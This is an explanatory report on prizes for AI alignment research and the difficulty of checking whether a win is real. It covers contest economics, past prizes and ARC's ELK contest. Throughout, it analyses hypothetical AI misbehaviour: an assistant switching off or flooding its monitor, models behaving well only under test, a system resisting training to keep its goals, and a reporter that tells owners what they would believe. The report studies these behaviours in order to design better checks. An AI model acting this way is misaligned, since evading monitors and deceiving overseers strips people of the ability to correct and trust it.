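# Prizes for AI alignment research and the problem of checking a win

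## What a research prize is and three ways to check a win

A research prize is money a sponsor pays for a result after someone has achieved it. Sponsors have used prizes to get vaccines, driverless vehicles and mathematical proofs, and some now offer them for work on AI alignment. Prizes depend on someone being able to tell that the result is real, which is often the hard part in alignment.

Alignment research studies how to build AI systems that do what people mean them to do, without harmful side effects, and that people can still oversee and correct. The worry behind it, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, is that methods that work on today's models may fail on more capable ones. Funders try to steer research towards this problem because they think it would otherwise get too little money. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M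 grant from Coefficient Giving* notes that nonprofit researchers have less capital than the companies that build the most advanced systems. Max Harms, who manages the much smaller Corrigibility Research Fund (2026), complains that even within AI safety nearly all the money goes to testing models, containing them or studying their internals. His fund supports work on corrigibility, roughly the property of an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off.

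### Grants, prizes and their relatives

A grant is money that a funder pays before the work is done, based on a proposal. The Alignment Project, an international fund that the UK AI Security Institute set up in 2025, made grants of £50,000 to £1 million in its first year, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*. The funder has to guess who will succeed, and applicants often know things about their own chances that they cannot credibly convey. Delaney's *AI safety prizes* gives this as one of its main arguments for paying after the work instead.

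In a target prize, the sponsor announces a goal in advance and pays whoever meets it first. The win condition is the stated test that an entry must pass. The best-known current example is the Clay Mathematics Institute's offer, made in 2000, of $1 million for the solution of each of seven famous problems.

In a judged contest, people pick the best entries. AI Alignment Awards ran one on corrigibility and on goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that fitted its training but differs from the one its designers intended. In a scored contest, a fixed measurement ranks the entries. The Alignment Research Center, or ARC (2026), launched one in June 2026 with a prize pool of at least $100,000. Entrants write an algorithm that receives the weights of a small, randomly generated neural network and estimates the network's average output over random inputs. The entry with the lowest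 mean squared error within a computing budget wins. Entrants could run the network on many random inputs and average the outputs, but ARC hopes for algorithms that do better by reading the weights. The two forms can be combined, and ARC's later rounds will also include a prize for the algorithmic idea that its staff like best.

A retroactive prize rewards work that already exists, with no win condition announced beforehand. Harms gave out $27,000 in retroactive prizes in July 2026 and another $48,000 in September, including $14,000 to the economist Rubi Hudson for a paper on goals that accept updates. He described the awards in *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (Harms, 2026) as one person's view and more ad hoc than he would like, and asked readers to put little weight on the exact sums.

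Bounties and advance market commitments are closely related to prizes. A bounty is a standing offer to pay for every finding of a certain kind, so it stays open after the first success. OpenAI (2026) opened one in March for ways people could abuse its products or make them unsafe. An advance market commitment is a pledge to top up the price of a product that does not yet exist, or is not yet for sale, once it meets technical benchmarks. The standard example is a $1.5 billion pledge for pneumococcal vaccines in poor countries, which Kremer, Levin and Snyder helped to design and later reviewed in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020). Delaney suggests a similar pledge for devices that would let a data centre run AI models but not train new ones.

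### How large the prizes are

Alignment prizes are small compared with grants. The Alignment Project drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60 projects with £27 million, an average of about £450,000 each. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Resolution, a nonprofit founded the month before, announced $160 million from the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's chief executive called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". Of the total, $108 million is firm, and the other $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much computing the group needs. The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation.

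AI Alignment Awards, by comparison, advertised prizes of up to $100,000 but warned that most would be far smaller. According to the AI Alignment Awards results, its judges read 118 submissions and gave seven prizes of $5,000 to $16,000 and five honourable mentions of $1,000. The total was at most $117,000, less than a thousandth of Resolution's grant. Most individual alignment prizes have paid out well under $1 million. Delaney considers a grand prize of perhaps billions of dollars for "solving alignment", but doubts that a single large prize at the end is the best approach.

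The comparison makes grants look slightly better than they are. A grant has to cover salaries and computing for the whole project, whereas a prize can attract work from many people whom the sponsor never pays. A prize also brings the winner some public honour. Harms gives both advantages as reasons for putting about half of his fund into prizes. The money may matter less to the richest entrants. OpenAI's attempt on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of Clay's seven, used about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours and cost an estimated $10 million or more in computing and electricity, ten times the value of the prize. The company said it would not seek the prize, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026).

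Grants and prizes both require someone to evaluate submissions. The Corrigibility Research Fund reported that Harms read over 100 applications for his first round of grants, which requested about $2.5 million in total, and could fund eight, for $132,000. Researchers don't have to apply for his retroactive prizes, which saves them trouble, but the sponsor of any prize still has to evaluate finished work, and there can be too much of it to handle easily. Google froze its bug bounty for open-source software in 2026 because of a flood of poor AI-generated reports. *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) describes the problem as common to several large technology companies. In November, OpenAI instead raised the top payout of its security bounty to $172,000 and began to pay more for high-quality reports, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to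 $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). A reliable demonstration of a flaw helps the company's engineers isolate it and see what harm it could do.

### Measurement, judgement and proof

A sponsor can check a win by measuring something, by asking people to judge, or by requiring a mathematical proof. For example, suppose a foundation offers $1 million for a way to train a coding assistant that never switches off the software that monitors it. The assistant works on a company's servers, handles a million jobs a day, and can edit its own code.

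The foundation might start with a measurement. It writes 10,000 test jobs in which switching off the monitor would make the work easier, and it pays the first entrant whose assistant leaves the monitor running in every one. This test is cheap to run and the same for every entrant, but a perfect score doesn't rule out a low failure rate. If the assistant switches off the monitor with probability *p* on each job, its chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)^10,000, which is still about 5% when *p* is 3 in 10,000. By the usual statistical standard, a perfect score therefore rules out only failure rates above 3 in 10,000. An assistant that does a million jobs a day could win the prize and still switch off the monitor 300 times a day.

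More tests would lower that number, but only if we assume that the assistant behaves in tests as it does at work. ARC doubts this for very capable systems, which may not fall for "honey pots", situations a tester sets up to tempt them. Entrants can also aim at the score itself. ARC warns that the tool that counts each entry's computation in its own contest is "definitely hackable", for instance by changing counts held in memory, and it makes contestants responsible for not hacking it. Delaney uses the verb "Goodhart" for the general problem, after the maxim that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it.

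The foundation might instead ask each entrant to explain why the assistant leaves the monitor alone, and have five researchers decide whom to believe. Judges can spot an entry that has gamed the tests, and they can reward a good idea that nobody had foreseen. But they cannot easily tell a plausible explanation, which people find convincing, from a faithful one, which correctly describes what produced the behaviour. Suppose an entrant finds a component of the network that becomes active whenever a job involves the monitor, and persuades the judges that this component keeps the assistant from stopping the monitor. The component actually only registers that the monitor is there, and the assistant has left the monitor running only because no job so far offered much to gain from stopping it. The judges could not have learned from the explanation that the assistant might stop the monitor once a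 job offered enough to gain. Entrants can make this problem worse if they learn what a panel likes and put their effort into what Delaney calls "looking good rather than being good".

A proof might let the foundation avoid both problems. The foundation publishes a theorem to be settled, which states that no sequence of commands available to the assistant, or to any later version it writes of itself, leads to a state in which the monitor is off. A valid proof covers every case, including those nobody thought to test, and a computer program can check it line by line. The weak point is then the theorem's statement. If "off" means that the monitoring program has stopped running, an assistant could flood the monitor with so many records that it loses the important ones. The theorem would still be true because the program is still running, but it would no longer be monitoring the assistant effectively.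 The same problem arises if the mathematical description of the servers leaves out a route to turning off the monitor that exists on the real ones. A proof checker would correctly accept the entry in both cases because the reasoning contains no error.

In practice, sponsors of proof prizes have also kept human judgement. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) requires a solution to appear in a refereed outlet, survive at least two years of scrutiny and win general acceptance among mathematicians. If the institute then thinks the case merits it, a committee of at least three people, including two experts in the area, examines the solution. The institute has sole discretion at each stage and does not have to explain its decisions.

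Those rules are now under strain. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven prize problems. Two weeks later, the Clay Mathematics Institute welcomed the news in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), but said that reaching "rigorous human understanding" would be arduous and defended the unhurried pace of its evaluation. Its prize is partly for understanding, which a computer check does not supply. Nobody disputes what the Riemann hypothesis states, but researchers might argue for years over whether an alignment theorem's definitions of "monitor", "off" and "goal" capture what matters, even if a computer could confirm the proof in an afternoon.

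### Why explanations and self-modification keep coming up

Delaney doubts that anyone can yet specify a solution to alignment, or even to a narrow part of it, in enough detail for a technical win condition. If he is right, much of the work of checking a win will fall to judges. And if a capable system can behave well in tests for the wrong reasons, those judges will want to know how it works inside. A large model contains billions of numbers, and judges will read someone's account of them, so the decision depends on how well people can assess such accounts. Judges of ARC's earlier ELK prize, for ways to get a model to report what it knows, also had to weigh arguments about methods that nobody could yet test directly.

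Sponsors can sometimes avoid this problem by planting the answer. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 for finding a trigger that the organisers had hidden in a model. The organisers knew the trigger, so they could check an entry at once. A model that nobody has tampered with has no known answer to check against, and success at finding planted flaws is evidence about finding natural ones only to the extent that the two are alike.

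Self-modification raises a different difficulty, because when the assistant in the invented prize edits its own code, it creates a successor that the foundation has not tested. Suppose each rewrite has a 99% chance of leaving the assistant's goals intact, independently of the others. The chance that the goals survive 100 rewrites is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and the chance that they survive 500 is below 1%. A sponsor who wants assurance about every successor would therefore like one argument that covers them all, and of the three checks only a proof could provide that. This is why the most ambitious target in the field is a system that provably keeps its goals as it rewrites itself.

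The case for a proof has gaps. The arithmetic assumes that nobody inspects the versions in between. People who test each successor and undo the bad edits could do much better than 37%, if they can keep up and their tests are good. Goal preservation also may not always be desirable. Hudson (2025) points out in *Corrigibility Transformation* that an AI can achieve most goals better if it goes on pursuing them, so a system that has only partly learned what its designers wanted has a reason to resist further training. The sponsor would not want to pay for a system that reliably kept slightly wrong goals through every rewrite, and would want the preserved goals to include a willingness to accept correction. The proof may also be hard to get, regardless of effort or money, because Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, limits what a formal system can establish about the reliability of its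 own proofs, and so how far an agent can vouch for a successor that reasons as it does.

The report next covers the economic theory of prizes and the record of alignment contests decided by judges, scores and proofs. It then discusses experiments on explanations of AI behaviour and the mathematics of agents that rewrite themselves, and concludes with what alignment prizes can be expected to do.

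## Economic theory: when a prize draws useful research

Economists usually compare prizes with grants and patents, and the comparison depends mostly on what the funder knows. Wright (1983) set out the choice between the three in *The Economics of Invention Incentives*. A grant-maker has to judge which researchers deserve money. A patent requires no judgement from the funder, because the inventor earns whatever buyers will pay, but buyers then face a monopoly price. The sponsor of a prize has to know roughly what a solution is worth and be able to recognise one, but can let researchers work out who should try. *Prizes vs Patents*, a review of this literature, concludes that prizes are not better than patents in general. They work best for inventions that are very valuable to society and easy to define.

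Suppose ten teams with equally promising proposals ask a foundation for money to solve the same problem. Each team's method would cost $50,000 to carry out, but only one will work. If the foundation funds one team at random, it has a 10% chance of getting a solution. If it funds all ten, it gets the solution but spends $500,000. If each team knows whether its own method will work, the foundation can instead offer a $100,000 prize. Only the team with the working method will enter, and the foundation will spend a fifth of what funding all ten would cost.

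The saving disappears if the teams know no more than the foundation does. Each team then sees a one-in-ten chance of winning $100,000, which is worth $10,000, so none will spend $50,000 on the attempt. The saving also disappears if the foundation can't tell a real solution from a convincing imitation, because the other nine teams then have a reason to enter too.

Patents are a poor fit for most alignment research. A method that makes AI systems safer benefits many people who never buy it, so its market price would understate its value, and a patent would discourage companies from using it. *Prices versus Prizes* (Spulber, 2014) argues that governments should not replace the market for inventions with prizes, because prices guide inventors towards what people need. This is a serious objection to a government prize for better batteries, for example, but it matters less in alignment, where few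 such prices exist and the practical choice is between prizes and grants.

### How much work a prize draws

In the simplest model of a contest, each entrant's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If you do a third of all the work, you have a one-in-three chance of the prize. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock.

Suppose the prize is *V*, one entrant spends *x*, and the others together spend *Y*. The entrant's expected profit is *Vx*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*. Spending one more dollar raises its expected winnings by *VY*/(*x* + *Y*)², and it should keep spending until that gain falls to a dollar. If *n* identical entrants each spend *x*, then *Y* is (*n* − 1)*x*, and the condition becomes *V*(*n* − 1)/(*n*²*x*) = 1. Each entrant therefore spends *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*².

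For a prize of $100,000, this gives the following amounts.

| Entrants | Each spends | All spend together | Expected profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25,000 | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| 10 | $9,000 | $90,000 | $1,000 |
| 100 | $990 | $99,000 | $10 |

The first row is easy to check. An entrant that raised its spending from $25,000 to $30,000 while its rival stayed at $25,000 would raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 54.5%. That increase is worth about $4,500, less than the extra $5,000 spent.

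In this model, the entrants together spend (*n* − 1)/*n* of the prize, whatever its size, so they never spend more than the prize. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) considers the case where each additional hour of work costs an entrant more than the last. In its model, doubling the prize doubles each entrant's effort but quadruples the cost of that effort, and above a certain prize size the entrants together spend more than they can win. A very large prize could then use up researchers' time worth more than the prize itself.

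Total effort also depends on the timing of the contest. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) shows that a few entrants can be enough to bring total effort close to the value of the prize if they move one after another, whereas it takes a great many if they all move at once. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that expected total effort stays below the value of the prize when a contest is split into a series of battles, and attributes this partly to discouragement.

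The sponsor, though, usually cares about the best entry rather than total effort. Older theory treated additional entrants as a problem because each one makes the others work less. Terwiesch and Xu (2008), in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, showed that the sponsor can still gain from a larger field because it can choose from more diverse solutions. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of finding a solution, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% with two attempts and about 40% with ten. Even if smaller budgets cut each attempt's chance to 2%, ten attempts would still have about an 18% chance of finding a solution.

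Data from 9,661 software contests support this. Additional competitors reduced everyone's effort, and on routine problems this effect was larger. On problems where nobody knew which approach would work, the greater chance of one exceptional solution mattered more, and larger fields did better. Alignment is surely closer to the second kind. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* corrects an error in Terwiesch and Xu's theory and shows that some of the most expert entrants may even work harder in a larger field, because they expect to have to beat a better runner-up.

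A large field is still a mistake when a problem needs a lot of work before it yields anything. If an entrant must spend $20,000 to get useful results, two entrants who spend $25,000 each will get some, while ten who spend $9,000 each will get none. The sponsor would do better to shortlist a few teams.

### What prizes discourage

Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours a week raising her method's score on a safety test and 20 finding out when the method fails. A prize for the highest score raises the pay for the first task but not the second. Her time is limited, so she moves hours to the score until her own interest in the failures outweighs the money. The prize could lower the value of her research even if she worked longer hours to win it.

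The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when an important part of a job is hard to measure, it can be best to pay no bonus for the part that is easy to measure. A salary or a grant leaves the researcher free to divide her time as she thinks best. This is a strong argument against scored alignment prizes, because it applies even when the score is accurate and nobody cheats. The invented prize for a coding assistant that leaves its monitor on would reward entrants only for results on the 10,000 test jobs, so they would have no reason to study how the assistant behaves elsewhere.

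Prizes also give people a reason to keep secrets. A researcher who publishes a promising half-finished result, or a list of things that didn't work, helps her rivals. Delaney considers this a serious drawback in fields where early results and shared tools are valuable, and adds that competing teams will waste effort reproducing each other's intermediate steps. He suggests smaller prizes for partial results and instructive failures, provided the winners share them.

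Some of this duplication is useful. In *Inducing Variety*, Letina and Schmutzler (2019) study how contests might encourage people to choose different approaches, since a sponsor who doesn't know which one will work benefits from having several under way. A prize can lead five teams to try five approaches, which is a kind of insurance, or to secretly write the same software, which is a waste.

Entrants also have to pay for their own work. In the contest with ten entrants, each has a 90% chance of losing $9,000, in return for an expected profit of $1,000. A company can treat that as one bet among many, but a graduate student with $20,000 in savings probably can't. *Pulling on AI safety with money*, an essay that argues for billions of dollars in prizes and similar commitments, proposes that investors pay promising contestants' costs in exchange for a share of the winnings. That would help,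 but the investors would have to guess who will succeed, and prizes are attractive because they spare the funder from guessing. If the investors guessed wrong, though, they would lose their own money and not the funder's. Delaney suggests combining prizes with grants.

### What past prizes can show

The historical evidence is mixed and doesn't support the more enthusiastic claims for prizes. The economic historian Zorina Khan, who has studied prizes in Britain, France and the United States, argues that the standard success stories, including the British prize for finding longitude at sea, are misleading. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that looked into alignment prizes in 2022, cites a colleague's summary of her work, according to which many historical prizes achieved less than people commonly believe, though prizes are useful in some contexts.

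The best evidence on the other side comes from farming. In *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, Liam Brunt, Josh Lerner and Tom Nicholas (2012) studied the awards that the Royal Agricultural Society of England gave at its annual shows between 1839 and 1939. The prizes drew many more competitors and also seem to have improved the quality of patents at the time, with medals having a larger effect than money.

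Sponsors may offer prizes in fields that are already moving fast, in which case the prize gets credit for inventions that would have come anyway. The agricultural society partly avoided this problem by accident, because for some of the period it chose prize categories by strict rotation, whether or not a technology was fashionable. The effect on patents was clearest under that scheme. This is about as good as historical evidence on prizes gets, but it doesn't show whether grants of the same size would have done more. The society also had an easy way to judge some entries, since it could test a reaper by running it in a field.

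Most other cases lack even that comparison. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to the first team that predicted viewers' film ratings with 10% less error than its own system. Three teams merged and won after three years. Nobody knows how much of the improvement would have happened without the prize, but the episode illustrates Holmström and Milgrom's point. The prize was awarded for accuracy alone, regardless of the cost of running the winning system, and Netflix's engineers later explained that the gain had not justified the work of putting the system into service.

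Sponsors can also break their promises. *Pulling on AI safety with money* recounts how XPRIZE, a foundation that runs large technology contests, changed the rules of one contest midway, and many competitors dropped out. Several contestants passed the objective rubric, but XPRIZE awarded no grand prize after the finals because they had failed a more subjective round of judging. The contest model predicts that entrants will do half as much work if they think there's a 50% chance that the sponsor will pay.

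People who know the same contest can disagree about whether it worked. According to *Pulling on AI safety with money*, Coefficient Giving was pleased with a prize for new ideas that cost about $100,000 and drew 150 good submissions, or under $700 for each. A commenter called Austin, replying to Delaney, thought the well-paid idea prizes from the same funder, then named Open Philanthropy, "weren't that good". He preferred a blog's book-review contest that offered much less money. The disagreement is about the value of the submissions, so counting them can't settle it.

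### Advance market commitments

The pneumococcal vaccine commitment avoided part of the checking problem by tying payment to use. Donors committed $1.5 billion, to be shared among manufacturers that promised to supply the vaccine to poor countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose. Each manufacturer's share was proportional to the amount it promised to supply. Donors paid this share as a top-up of $3.50 a dose until it ran out, so the manufacturer's first doses earned $7 each. The vaccine had to meet a technical specification, but most of the money also depended on countries ordering it, so health ministries could still have refused to buy it if the specification had missed something important.

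Kremer, Levin and Snyder count three vaccines developed, more than 150 million children immunised and an estimated 700,000 lives saved. They also compare these results with the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment and took longer to reach children in poor countries. This is reasonable evidence that the money sped up distribution, but much weaker evidence that it led to invention, because the first manufacturers were already far along in developing their vaccines when the donors made the pledge.

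An alignment sponsor could copy the idea by paying for each AI company that adopts a new safety method. But a company might adopt a method because it's cheap or looks good, or because the inventor paid it to. *Prizes and patents* analyses this problem in general and finds that well-designed prizes can produce the efficient amount of innovation if the innovator can't manipulate the market information the prizes depend on. If the innovator can manipulate it, through bribes or by buying back the product, patents are necessary. Physical devices, such as Delaney's hardware for data centres that would run models but not train them, come much closer than training methods to meeting the condition for efficient prizes.

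Designing such a commitment is also expensive. *Pulling on AI safety with money* puts the cost of planning the vaccine commitment at $1 million to $2 million, a figure its author got from the AI model Claude. It argues that a similar sum would be well spent on choosing targets for AI safety.

### Would a billion dollars buy much research?

In 2022 a researcher at Rethink Priorities spent about 16 hours estimating what a very large alignment prize would achieve. He described the result as preliminary and probably mistaken in places, but few others have attempted a numerical estimate.

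He began with the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prizes. Superlinear, an organisation that had also considered a very large prize, estimated that people had spent a million hours on one of the problems, P versus NP. He multiplied by seven to get 7 million hours over about 20 years. He then guessed that a reasonably well-run alignment prize would be a fortieth as attractive, which gives 175,000 hours. He estimated that this would add about 5% to all the hours ever spent on AI safety.

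A $1 billion prize would cost about $5,700 for each hour of work it drew. He doubted that the last $900 million would draw many more entries. A $100 million prize would cost about $570 an hour if it drew the same number of hours, and about $710 if it drew 80% as many. He also gave a 5% chance that the prize would do a quarter as well as the Millennium Prizes and draw 1.75 million hours. The $1 billion prize would then cost about $570 an hour.

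These figures overstate the cost in one respect, because the sponsor pays only if someone wins. If the chance of that were only 10%, the expected cost of the billion-dollar prize would be about $570 an hour even in the ordinary case. The sponsor would still have to keep the money available for years, and Rethink Priorities warns that a prize nobody wins could damage the field's reputation.

The comparison with the Millennium Prizes is much weaker than the arithmetic. The seven prizes total $7 million, so the estimate of 7 million hours implies that the institute bought mathematicians' time for an implausible dollar an hour. In the contest model, $7 million would draw at most $7 million worth of work, which at $50 an hour is 140,000 hours, or 2% of the estimate. If the other 98% is real, it came from curiosity, ambition and the fame of problems that mathematicians cared about long before 2000.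 In a later note, Rethink Priorities concedes part of this, citing the prizes' prestige among academics and suggesting that existing alignment and machine learning contests would make a better baseline.

So the Millennium Prizes don't show what additional money would buy, and an estimate based on them could be too high or too low. An alignment prize would have less prestige but offer far more money. If entrants were certain that someone would win $1 billion, the contest model predicts nearly $1 billion of work, or about 5 million hours at $200 an hour. At the same rate, it predicts 175,000 hours if entrants think there is only about a 3.5% chance that anyone will be paid. That belief seems plausible for a prize for "solving alignment" with no agreed win condition.

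Hours of human research may also no longer be the right unit. OpenAI's attempt on the Navier–Stokes problem took 880,000 agent-hours, five times the Rethink Priorities figure, at roughly $11 per hour. An agent-hour is not equivalent to an hour of a good researcher's work, but a large prize today would attract a lot of agent work, and the sponsor would have to check the submissions.

A larger prize makes that checking harder. Suppose an entrant can produce a convincing imitation of a solution for $5,000. Submitting it is profitable on average if the judges accept more than 5% of such imitations for a $100,000 prize, or more than one in 200,000 for a $1 billion prize. No panel of experts has an error rate that low when judging alignment work. A sponsor could charge an entry fee or require an expensive demonstration, but either would keep out poorer entrants.

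Rethink Priorities was "mildly excited" about a large prize, but only if the sponsor ran it especially well. The main obstacle was the lack of a question worth the money. Its researcher wanted near-consensus among alignment researchers that the question mattered, and a win condition clearer than the approval of five of them. He also paraphrases someone he talked to privately, who thought several $10 million contests would probably do better than one $100 million contest because they could appeal separately to mathematicians, philosophers and machine learning researchers. That seems right, and splitting the money would also limit the damage from any one badly chosen question.

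### Which kinds of research suit a prize

Delaney's July 2026 essay goes through AI safety research area by area. He is most optimistic about compute verification, or ways to check how a data centre uses its chips. Experts can already describe what they want in technical detail. A sponsor could pay for a working device that met set targets for cost and quality.

He next imagines a benchmark for AI control, the study of how to get useful work safely out of a model that may be hostile. Entrants would use a weak model to supervise a stronger one that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave. To win, a supervisor would have to catch a minimum share of the malicious actions within a computing budget. This would be easy to score, but a supervisor tuned to catch the behaviour that researchers had put in might miss misbehaviour that a model developed on its own.

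He thinks prizes would also suit some problems in interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, because progress is easy to check. But he worries that the field changes quickly. For example, he says researchers have come to use sparse autoencoders less. These tools separate a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret, and a prize for improving them could have paid for work that few people wanted by the time it was finished. For alignment science in general, he suggests awards for the best paper at a conference or the best work of the year, perhaps only for researchers outside the leading companies, because those researchers have more use for the cash. He thinks AI policy is too subjective for prizes.

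Delaney also argues that a funder who expects high investment returns can keep the money invested, pay the prize later, and perhaps more than double what it has to give. According to one reply, this works only if the funder expects better returns than the researchers do. If everyone can double their money in a year, a researcher values £1 million now as much as £2 million next year, and the funder has gained nothing. The reply is correct, and the problem is worse for researchers who need the money to live on. Delaney's other reason to wait is that more advanced AI may help to evaluate the entries. The objection about returns doesn't apply to this reason, which holds if that AI can be trusted to judge them.

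Another reply proposes a much longer wait, through a "Rolling Hindsight prize". For each of ten years of work, a new jury each year for the next decade would award $10 million to whoever had done most to make things go well in the original year. The scheme would make 100 awards and cost $1 billion. Later juries would know more about which work had mattered, which would help in a field where results are hard to judge at first. But a researcher in 2027 can hardly guess what a jury will admire in 2037, so the scheme would be better at rewarding good work than at directing it.

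On the forum version of Delaney's essay, Austin argued that people who like prizes underestimate the work of finding entrants. He said organisers have to approach them, give fast feedback and make it easy to take part. He thought a yearly "Nobel prize" for AI safety could run mainly on prestige. Another commenter, Chris Leong, replied that money can help create that prestige. The agricultural society's medals partly support Austin's view, but farmers and manufacturers already respected the society.

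A commenter on *Pulling on AI safety with money* argued that many questions in technical alignment have no reliable measure of success, and that where one exists, a sponsor may be able to have an AI system work on the question directly. The author replied that current AI is worst at problems where the goal is explicit but nobody knows a method, and that prizes should target those. Recent AI work on famous mathematical problems has weakened that reply. For a well-specified problem, a sponsor now has to compare the cost of a prize with the cost of computing.

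### The AI Grand Challenges bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026) would require the National Science Foundation to start a public programme of AI prizes within a year of the bill becoming law. Most of its 16 categories are uses of AI in fields such as health, energy and farming, but one covers problems with AI itself, including interpretability, explainability and safety. Each winner would get at least $1 million, and each winner of a compulsory cancer challenge at least $10 million.

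For each challenge, the foundation would have to publish a well-defined problem, success metrics and a protocol for validating entries. That is sensible for most of the listed challenges but awkward for explainability, because researchers don't agree on how to measure whether an explanation is true of a model. An official who has to publish a metric will probably choose something easy to measure, and entrants will work on that. Only US companies, citizens and permanent residents could win, which would exclude many alignment researchers. According to Congress.wiki (2026), well-funded firms may also have an advantage over academic groups and start-ups.

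FedScoop's *NSF would award millions in AI prizes under bipartisan Senate bill* covered an earlier version of the AI Grand Challenges Act in 2024. Sponsors introduced the current version in both chambers of Congress on 9 February 2026. Legilist's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026) shows no action on the Senate bill since its referral to committee that day, and Policy Soup's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026) lists the House version as still with the science committee. The bill provides no money for the prizes, but it would let the National Science Foundation accept funds from other agencies, companies and nonprofits.

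A similar programme appears in a much longer discussion draft from June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The draft would also have Congress's auditors study whether federal prizes had produced technology that would not otherwise exist, and whether a grant or contract would have done the same. Few sponsors have tried to find that out, and the study could be more useful to designers of alignment prizes than the prizes themselves. The study's prospects are uncertain. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that members introduced a stand-alone bill drawn from the draft in July, and that the bill proposes audits and transparency reports for the developers of the most advanced models.

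## The record of alignment contests decided by judges

Alignment researchers have run judged contests since 2017, and most organisers have published how many entries they received and what they paid. The contests differ mainly in what the judges had to decide. Some picked the work they thought best, while others decided whether an idea survived a list of known objections or whether an essay had changed their minds.

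### The AI Alignment Prize

Zvi Mowshowitz, Vladimir Slepnev and Paul Christiano launched the AI Alignment Prize in November 2017. They paid for whichever work on alignment they judged best, without setting a particular problem. They had planned to give out $5,000 in the first round but raised the total to $15,000 after more than 40 entries arrived in eight weeks, far more than they had hoped.

| Round | Entries | Winners | Paid | Paid per entry |
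|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 40 | 6 | $15,000 | $375 |
| 2 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| 3 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

The organisers stopped after the fourth round, in 2019, saying that the prize had too little prestige and took a lot of their time to run. The number of entries fell by three quarters between the first round and the last, even though the average payment per entry rose more than fivefold, which fits the point about prestige. If money had been the main attraction, the higher average payment should have kept people entering. But entrants couldn't know how few rivals they would have, so they may not have noticed that their chances had improved.

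The prizes were also small for the work involved. One reader who had not entered guessed that a winning entry would take about a month, and the first six winners got an average of $2,500 each. The same reader thought every winner either already worked on alignment full time or had financial support that let them do so. A third-round winner replied that he had been studying and doing research on molecule design, and had developed his idea in his spare time.

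### ELK: getting a model to report what it knows

In early 2022, four years before its contest on estimating the outputs of neural networks, ARC ran a contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). ELK is the problem of training a model to report what it knows rather than what a person would believe.

Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) illustrates the problem using the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI controls the vault's locks, traps and cameras, and has learned to predict what will happen there. To predict well, it may have to keep track of things the cameras miss. If a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens, the picture looks the same, but the AI's internal calculations may still contain the information that the diamond is gone. The owners want a second component, called a reporter, to read that information and answer questions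 such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

The obvious way to train a reporter is to adjust it until it agrees with people on videos where they are sure of the answer. Two different kinds of reporter would pass this training. A direct translator reports what the AI's calculations imply about the diamond. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. If people labelled every training video correctly, both reporters give the same answers in training. They differ only when the cameras fool people, which is when the owners most need the truth. If people got even one label wrong, the human simulator scores better because it repeats their mistake.

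The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had thought of about a dozen ways to favour the direct translator, and for each it could describe a situation in which the method would fail. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for any training strategy that handled every counterexample published so far, so that ARC would need to invent a new one to break it. An idea that ARC had not considered could earn $50,000 if it looked promising enough or if ARC needed a new idea to break it. When ARC added a counterexample to the public list, later entrants had to handle that one too.

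One proposal is to prefer simple reporters. Suppose the AI has already worked out where the diamond is and stores the answer as three coordinates. A direct translator then needs only enough code to find and convert those numbers, perhaps 1,000 lines, while a human simulator needs a model of how people interpret what they see, perhaps 100,000 lines. If the designers penalise long programs, training should arrive at the direct translator.

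The counterexample is an AI that represents the vault atom by atom. Nothing in it corresponds to "the diamond", so a direct translator must spell out which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond, a vault or a thief. That might take a million lines, while the human simulator still takes 100,000 because people's concepts haven't changed, so the penalty now favours the wrong reporter. An entrant could try to penalise slow programs instead, but ARC's list includes a counterexample to that too. A single human concept might depend on so much of the AI's enormous model of the world that translating it honestly would take far longer than guessing what a person would think.

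ARC conceded that the atom-by-atom AI was not particularly realistic, but it wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, since the method might one day have to work on systems much more capable than their designers. According to Astral Codex Ten, ARC gave a similar answer to a proposal to stage thefts, in which a clever operator steals the diamond in ways that fool everyone watching, then labels the videos truthfully. A human simulator that reported the watchers' beliefs would fail. But a reporter that simulated the operator would pass every test she could set, and a capable AI might find tricks that she could never think of.

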